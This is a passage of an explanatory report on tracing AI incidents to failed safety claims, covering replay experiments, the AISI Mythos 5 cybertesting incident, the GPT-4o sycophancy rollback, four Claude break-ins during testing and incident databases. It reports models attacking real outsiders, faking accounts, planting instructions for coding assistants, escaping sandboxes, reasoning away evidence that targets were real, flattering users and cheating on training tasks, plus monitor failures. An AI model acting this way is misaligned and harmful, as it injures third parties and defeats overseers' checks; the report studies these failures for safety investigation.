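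Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility in 2004. A factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor would prevent the harm. The leak and the miss each score 1, because correcting either would have prevented the harm. The threshold and the filter each score 1/2, because the investigator has to correct one before correcting the other makes a difference. The scores needn't add up to 1, and they don't measure carelessness. They also depend on how the investigator divides up the factors. If the investigator described the filter fault as two separate faults, each sufficient, the threshold and both filter faults would each score 1/3.

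The definition is more useful as a reason to test combinations of changes. With ten suspected factors, there are ten single changes and 45 pairs to test, which is often practical for software. Testing all 1,023 combinations usually isn't, so the investigator needs some idea of which factors could substitute for each other.

### False claims that did not cause the harm

To attribute an incident to a safety claim, investigators must show that the claim was false and that this contributed to the harm. Suppose the monitor stops only 80% of harmful attempts, so C3 is false, but a network fault had disconnected the monitor on the night the hospital lost its records. A monitor that met C3 would have been disconnected too. The developer should still withdraw C3, but if it names C3 as the cause, it may not repair the network fault.

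To test whether a false claim contributed to an incident, the investigator replays the incident as if the claim were true and checks whether the harm disappears. This is harder when the claim is about a rate. In the earlier example, the developer assumed that the monitor would miss at most 10% of the attempts that escaped the sandbox, but it missed 38%. A monitor that met the assumption could still have missed the hospital's command. But it would have missed at most 10 of every 100 escapes, so it would have caught at least 28 of the 38 that the real monitor missed. Unless the hospital's case differed from the others in some relevant way, there is at least a 28/38 chance, or about 74%, that the false assumption made the difference.

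A claim can also contribute to an incident through the decision that relied on it. If the developer had known about the 38%, it might have delayed the release or taken away the agent's access to live databases. Nobody can test what the developer would have done by replaying the agent. The best evidence would be a rule, written before release, for what the developer would do if the monitor missed more than 10%.

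### Replaying a model whose output varies

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful action in one run and a harmless one in the next. If the original conditions lead to harm 70% of the time, a single edited replay has a 30% chance of ending safely even if the edit did nothing. Investigators therefore use resampling. They pick a point in the recorded transcript, run the model from there many times without any edit to get a baseline, and then run it many more times with one thing changed.

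Suppose the coding agent attacked another company's server during a task, and its developer has two possible explanations: the agent thought the server was a dummy, or nobody told it which systems it was allowed to touch. The investigator goes back to the step before the attack and runs 50 replays under each condition.

| Condition | Replays ending in harm | Rate | Drop from baseline | 95% margin |
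|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35 of 50 | 70% | – | – |
| Target shown to be real | 33 of 50 | 66% | 4 points | ±18 points |
| Permitted scope stated | 5 of 50 | 10% | 60 points | ±15 points |

The margins come from the usual approximation for the difference between two proportions. For the first edit it is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.66 × 0.34/50) ≈ 0.18

Showing that the target was real could have reduced the harm by as much as 22 points or increased it by as much as 14, so the information may have had some effect. But mistaking the server for a dummy is very unlikely to have been the main explanation, because correcting the mistake should then have prevented most of the attacks. Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take about 1,000 replays per condition.

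The scope statement reduced the rate by somewhere between 45 and 75 percentage points, so its absence was probably a cause of the original attack. By the same reasoning as for the monitor, at least about six in seven of the harmful baseline runs would have ended safely with the statement in place.

The safety argument depends on the attack rates as well as the differences between them. If the developer claimed that the agent does not attack systems it has good reason to think are real, 33 attacks in 50 replays contradict the claim, whatever the baseline was. If the developer proposes always stating the scope as a fix, that may not be enough, because five attacks still occurred when the scope was stated. With only 50 replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

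Some of the effect might come from the interruption rather than the content of the added text. The investigator can check this by running another condition with an irrelevant message of the same length in the same place. They should also try more than one starting point, because the model may carry on with what it was doing if the replay starts late, and may never reach the situation in question if it starts early.

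### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

One of the most thorough published replays of this kind examines an incident that occurred in testing, not in customer use. In July 2026, AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. AISI ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

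In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a malicious code change, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm, so it was not an incident under the OECD's definition.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggested that it took them for part of the exercise. If this was why it attacked, the failed assumption would be that the model could tell real people from simulated ones, and clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

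The researchers started the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room for new text. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses, based on the original transcripts, so nothing reached the internet. The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones in every condition, so the baseline also differed from the original incident.

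They then added up to 16 clarifications, two at a time, and ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels. Some clarifications stated that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, or that the attack would affect real people. Another stated that nothing in the exercise network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not reach the hidden text.

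The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued in every one of the 25 replays, so the true rate was probably at least 86%. But when the researchers stopped the model and asked, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model had therefore picked up the information, at least when answering questions, so simple mistaken identity can't explain the attacks.

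Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a large effect, with the model continuing in only 3 of 25 replays. The section repeated earlier clarifications that the maintainers were real and out of scope, but it also told the model not to attack them and to undo what it had already done to them. One of these two orders probably made the difference, or perhaps the prominent heading did. The researchers made all three changes at once, so their results can't separate these explanations.

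The model's own plan may partly explain why the facts had so little effect. Even with all 16 clarifications, the summary listed the malicious code change among the next steps, with a note that it would not help. The replays therefore tested whether new facts could outweigh a plan the model had already made. This is realistic, because agents on long tasks often work from their own notes, but it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen the attack if it had known those facts from the start. Anthropic found something similar when it resampled other incidents, where a reminder of the permitted scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

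A further experiment suggests that the attack influenced what the model said about its target. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Yet another model reviewed the tool outputs and judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, while it found evidence for a link in only one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. The result fits that interpretation, but it relies on one AI model's judgement of another.

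Other models often continued the attack too. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 replays, counting preparations as well as completed or attempted actions. When asked, most of the models also said that the attack would harm a real person. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

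The researchers also built 100 new scenarios in which a model had so far failed to solve an exercise but had not yet attacked an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of these runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although both had often continued the original attack in the replays. The two experiments used different measures, so their results are hard to compare exactly, but they suggest that a model that continues an attack when replayed from the middle would not necessarily have started it.

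Open internet access can be identified as one cause of the incident without a replay, because the model could not have reached the maintainer without it. As in the earlier case of two safeguards, either an isolated network or a more restrained model would have prevented the attack. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. That removes the danger to outsiders during testing, but any claim that Mythos 5 will leave real people alone once it knows they are real still needs to be withdrawn for tasks like this one with the filters off.

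### Finding the responsible agent automatically

Choosing which step to edit is difficult when several agents have exchanged hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried to get AI models to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The decisive error in each log is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

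Human annotators applied this but-for test by reading the logs, without replaying the runs. The automated methods gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved the log to narrow the search. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by prompting the model to infer why a step went wrong, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. The model found the right step in 47.5% of logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% from hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the baseline. However, the method did not rerun the task with the correction to check the prediction.

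*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) forms a hypothesis about what caused a failure, edits a message or plan at the suspected point to correct it, and runs the system again. On two sets of tasks for a team of general-purpose agents, this turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses. A confirmed hypothesis is more useful to an investigator than a correct guess on a benchmark because the rerun provides evidence for it.

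All these scores come from 2025 models. Current ones would probably do better, but they won't remove a problem in the question itself. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failed run, much as either safeguard would have saved the hospital's records. Who&When picks the earliest, which gives each such log one right answer, but the later errors are just as causal. If a run contains two separate errors that are each enough to ruin it, correcting only one won't make it succeed, so the run has no decisive error by the benchmark's definition.

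The benchmark also covers failed tasks, which may not involve any harm, and each answer is a step in a log rather than a failed safety claim.

### Limits of replays

An edited transcript may contain signs that someone has changed it. In AISI's study, some summaries contained instructions to pursue a lead and also not to attack the people involved, and Mythos 5 sometimes remarked on the contradiction. Instructions normally come from the user or the system prompt, so the model might have responded differently to the same words in either of those places. Making small edits and testing several wordings of the same point both help. If every version has a similar effect, the wording is unlikely to be responsible.

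Models may also recognise that they are in a test, which can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it so often recognised the simulation. In 89% of runs of the new scenarios, it stated that its tools' results were fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the new scenarios, so its results are easier to interpret.

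The original environment may no longer exist, even if the developer has kept the model. For example, a person who received a suspicious message in July will not react to it in October as if it were new. AISI had to simulate the tools' responses. An investigator can check a simulator by first replaying the incident without edits and comparing the results with the original. If the original action almost never recurs, the simulation may be poor or the action may have been rare, and the replays alone won't show which.

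A replay can show that an order to stop changed what Mythos 5 did, but not why Anthropic's training produced a model that needed the order. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training favoured models whose reasoning helps them finish tasks, whether or not the evidence supports it. They had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic did have access when it studied a separate incident, and could not identify a single root cause. Testing a cause in training the same way would mean training two models with one difference between their training and comparing them, which is far more expensive than running one model another 50 times. Replays can therefore often show a developer which claim about a model to withdraw, but not how to train a model for which the claim would be true.

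## Two AI incidents traced to their safety claims: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude in 2026

Developers rarely publish enough about an incident for an outsider to trace it to a safety claim. OpenAI came close in 2025, after it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, as did Anthropic in 2026, after it found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The ChatGPT update was in public use, but the Claude incidents all happened in Anthropic's own testing, with the usual protections against hacking switched off, so they are weaker evidence about what customers can expect.

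### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen from early use that something was wrong, and staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

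About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts. Neither account identifies anyone who was harmed, so the release may count only as a near miss under the OECD's definition.

In the first account, OpenAI blamed its training for relying too much on short-term feedback, but it didn't explain how the update had passed the company's checks. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Only the second account is useful to an investigator, because it describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model.

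OpenAI didn't publish a safety argument for the update, which it expected to be fairly subtle. From the second account, an outsider can reconstruct roughly this one:

- G1: The update gives malicious users no dangerous help, and it answers questions about subjects such as suicide and health acceptably.
- G2: It scores well on tests of ability, conversation and personality, so it behaves well with ordinary users.
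- G3: The people who tried it in a small trial liked it, so it is good for users.
- G4: Some expert testers' doubts do not outweigh G2 and G3.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered the harms in G1. The reply about hunger suggests that G1 may have been false too, but OpenAI doesn't report how the update scored on those tests.

G2 failed because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The scores may have been accurate, but they couldn't support a conclusion about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

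The inference in G3 was worse, because a trial that measures approval can make flattery look like an improvement. Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, that a sycophantic update wins such a trial 80% of the time and that any other update wins it 60% of the time. After a win, the probability that the update is sycophantic is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13

With these invented numbers, a good result should make the developer slightly more worried about sycophancy. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials count the same kind of rating. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings would make the model more flattering, and using the same kind of rating in the trial would hide the problem.

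The testers' doubts were the only contrary evidence. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Hindsight may make the decision look worse than it was. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates, and OpenAI doesn't say how often those doubts prove justified. This objection applies less to the problem with G3, since anyone could have noticed before the release that people tend to like flattery.

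If OpenAI had acted on the testers' doubts, it would have held the update back, so G4 passes the but-for test. A sycophancy test would probably have had the same effect, but this is harder to confirm because OpenAI reports no sycophancy score for the withdrawn version.

OpenAI is less certain about why training made the model sycophantic. In its first account, it presented the reliance on short-term feedback as an established cause, but in its second it called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including the rating signal, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report testing this by training versions of the model with different combinations of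 the changes.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also promised to let behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even if the trial went well and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. Previously it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. The promise amounts to withdrawing G4. OpenAI gave no threshold for the new tests, though, so someone investigating a later update might know its sycophancy score but not whether that score should have blocked the release. The faulty inference in G3 also applies beyond flattery, because a trial of what users like is poor evidence against any harm that users enjoy, including emotional dependence.

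### Four break-ins during testing

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. The four incidents involved seven runs.

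| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model deleted a user's account and later lost access |
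| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the test shut it down, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, and each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

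Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a search method well. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

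Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

The figures don't measure how readily Claude attacks real systems. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most runs may not have had both an open connection and a target the model couldn't reach. An investigator would need to know how many runs had both, and neither of Anthropic's accounts includes that number.

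### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. The models had called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

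By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models' behaviour, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it named two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

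Resampling gave the best evidence for the new diagnosis. Researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, adding signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with the signs and about 11% without them. It took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, the signs should have made such actions less frequent.

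Another replay experiment supports part of the July diagnosis. When researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. So its assessment of its surroundings did affect its behavior, but it continued despite serious doubt and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which fits recklessness better than an innocent mistake. The replays have the usual weakness of starting partway through a run.

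Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated the exercise as permission to attack. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of replays, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was long established. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly limited to reading data. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

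The replays also removed Anthropic's reason to be encouraged by its internal model, which had originally backed off. When restarted from the point where it had done so, the model backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But if the same bias affected every stretch, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

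A second kind of evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the incident's tool outputs one at a time. They judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. For the internal model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating whether the internet was real.

The percentages make this comparison look more convincing than it is. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on its task and often made no comment. The fresh copies also hadn't seen the prompt that said there was no internet access. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and sees an output that is five times as likely on the real internet. The probability that the internet is real rises only to about 5%, so the model can still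 reasonably believe it is in a simulation. After four such outputs, if they are independent, the probability reaches about 86%. Mythos 5 saw far more than four, so the prompt can explain how it interpreted the first few but hardly explains how it interpreted the rest.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share later fell to almost zero, even as evidence of a real connection grew. This suggests that the model recognized the risk early on and then reasoned it away. However, its answers depended on how researchers asked. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when they described the exchange as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

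The weakest evidence came from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. One tool translates activations into short descriptions, which sometimes contain things the model never represented. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%). Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.

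It is therefore well established that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 acted recklessly, because the conclusion rests on what they did when the evidence changed. Biased reasoning is the most likely explanation for why Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, but that conclusion depends more on interpreting what the model wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

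### Four implied claims

Anthropic published no safety argument for these tests, so the following claims are reconstructed from its accounts after the incidents. Anthropic may never have relied on them in this form.

| Label | Implied claim | Did it fail? | Was its failure needed for the harm? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The test environment was sealed off from the internet | Yes, in all four incidents | Yes, unless the models would have broken out of a sealed environment | Very high. The open connection is a plain fact about the set-up |
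| E2 | A model that met real systems would stop | Yes for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The internal model stopped only after a break-in | Yes. A model that stopped at once would have done little or no damage | High for Opus 4.7, fairly high for Mythos 5, lower for the other two |
| E3 | Audits before release would reveal severe misalignment | Yes. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of behaviour this severe | Unclear. An audit might have come too late to affect the tests | High that it failed, low on whether this contributed |
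| E4 | Monitoring would notice | Yes. The January incident went unnoticed until August | Yes for live monitoring that could halt a run. Later review could only have prevented later incidents | High that it failed, fairly high that this contributed |

Both of Anthropic's diagnoses are compatible with the table. It emphasised E1 in July and E2 in September, but the incidents required both to fail, so the but-for test can't rank them. Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's tests, where Anthropic points out that internet access was deliberate. An accidental connection therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

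E1 and E2 were not independent. The misconfiguration gave the models a way out and made the prompt false, so they had reason to think whatever they reached was simulated. E2 was most likely to fail when Anthropic needed it, much as the hypothetical coding agent's monitor failed on the attempts that escaped the sandbox. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies when the set-up is wrong.

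The four claims leave out another assumption, that a model could either finish its task or abandon it. The early Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to end the exercise seven more times before or during its search for other ways in. The internal model also began looking elsewhere after its target shut down. When researchers replayed that moment and explicitly allowed the model to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns. The lack of a working way to quit may have mattered as much to these two incidents as anything about the models' reasoning. Partners must now check that an exercise is solvable before they run it.

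Anthropic said in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. This suggests a shorter argument than the one in the table. On that reading, E1 was almost the whole argument, and E2 to E4 were backups that nobody had established. The causes of the harm are the same either way, but the lesson differs. If Anthropic relied on all four, it would have to find out why it overrated three of them. Its error would be different if it relied on E1 alone, because it would have based the whole argument on one unverified fact.

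For E4, Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact, and that the largest gap was in outside companies' tests. It has since tried its monitors on the incident transcripts. The new monitors, which can block an action and end a run, reliably catch this behaviour, but Anthropic built them in response to these incidents. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts later, would probably have missed one incident because the model's reasoning misled it. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can fail at the same time as the model, so E2 and E4 may not be independent either.

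### What Anthropic had reported before

Anthropic had already seen both kinds of misalignment. It had reported in earlier system cards that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business after calling it unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. But Anthropic had not been measuring biased reasoning closely, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It also underestimated how severe the consequences of such misalignment could be.

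The incidents bear on several claims in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 4 is that the expected harm is also low from severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered and that appears only in particular contexts. The break-ins don't refute either claim, since the argument is mainly about catastrophic harm and these incidents were far from catastrophic. They do weaken the support for Claim 3.4, which is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That claim relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, and an assessment that missed this behaviour in one setting could miss worse behaviour in others. However, the misalignment in these incidents was narrow, and Claim 3.4 is about pervasive misalignment.

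An outside review had also relied partly on the absence of known incidents. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was accurate about public use, since the January break-in involved an early version in a test. But Anthropic's files already contained a record of the break-in that nobody had found.

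Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to estimate what it could do. This work could not have filled the gap, because a test of ability provides little evidence about E2, which concerns what a model does when it should stop.

### Rebuilding the situation with newer models

Anthropic tested how other models would behave by building simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

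| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, in separate coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly an outlier in the hacking exercise. The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the real incidents include runs by those two models or their relatives. The hacking results therefore give little support to Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately to signs that a situation is real. The coding tasks show more evidence of progress, since Mythos 5.1 almost never tested the sandbox's limits.

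The percentages come from exercises run by an AI system that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they aren't estimates of how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create comparable conditions. The exercises were also fake, and the models had good reason to think so. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had described the situation as fake in some way. About a quarter of the time, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or accounts it met were bots or actors.

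The exercises therefore can't directly test whether a newer model would stop if it encountered real systems. They show that some models still treat a suspected simulation as permission to do harm, which is dangerous if the suspicion can be wrong. Anthropic now includes these exercises in its standard pre-release testing, so E3 now has evidence for this situation.

### The search for a cause in training

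Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one. Milder forms appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its results. Typically, a model decided it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't detect it. In Mythos 5, such reasoning fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, whereas it should have become more common if the rewards had been reinforcing it directly.

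A rarer pattern looked more like the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Models that spend most of their training in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but Anthropic hasn't shown that this caused the break-in.

It did find a probable contributing cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it ran into a legitimate obstacle. The second left them out, partly because staff suspected the exercises made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more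 usable.

Anthropic's choice resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o. In both cases people liked the new version, and the developer treated weak evidence of a problem as evidence that there was none. Anthropic could have kept testing until it was confident that any deterioration was below a stated margin.

The two versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions to the user, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the missing exercises. For a better comparison, Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. Across 12 scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Including them would probably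 have reduced biased reasoning, but the result doesn't show that it would have prevented the break-in.

Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass only by cheating, contributed to the incidents. In an experiment from its August account, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. The result makes cheating a plausible cause of such attacks in general, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't trained in that way.

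### METR's investigation

Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. The September diagnosis is more credible than most companies' accounts of their own failures because it is less favourable to Anthropic than the diagnosis it replaced. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious run, but they can't repeat the activation analysis or examine the training.

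METR is in a better position to do so. Anthropic says it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. By early December 2026, METR had not published its findings.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report are not a substitute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a much larger amount of private data, but it covers how much AI is speeding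 up AI research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

METR's report could add the most to the entries for E2. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

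## What public AI incident databases record about causes

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own failures, which few companies do. For most AI incidents, outsiders have to rely on press reports, court papers and researchers' write-ups. Several organisations collect these in public databases, mainly to help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

### Five collections

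Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group everything about one event under a numbered incident. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) counts 1,597 incidents in a copy of the database from 27 July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions between May and July, or about 50 a month. A record has a title, a description, a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

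AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in a similar way but also accepts controversies, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. It listed 905 cases in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIAAIC with the AIID in September 2026 and, after merging duplicates, counted 2,872 incidents since the start of 2016.

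The OECD's monitor is larger because it is mostly automated. It groups news articles into events, and an AI system labels each event as an incident or a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm). Globaia puts the total at over 14,000 entries. Allmendinger and colleagues removed the hazards and anything already in the other two collections, which left 6,129 incidents. Each OECD entry includes an AI-generated reason for its label. In one, the reason is that a content-suggestion feature used personal data without consent, which violated people's privacy rights. This explains why the event counts as an incident, but not why the developer released the feature.

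The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no reports of its own.

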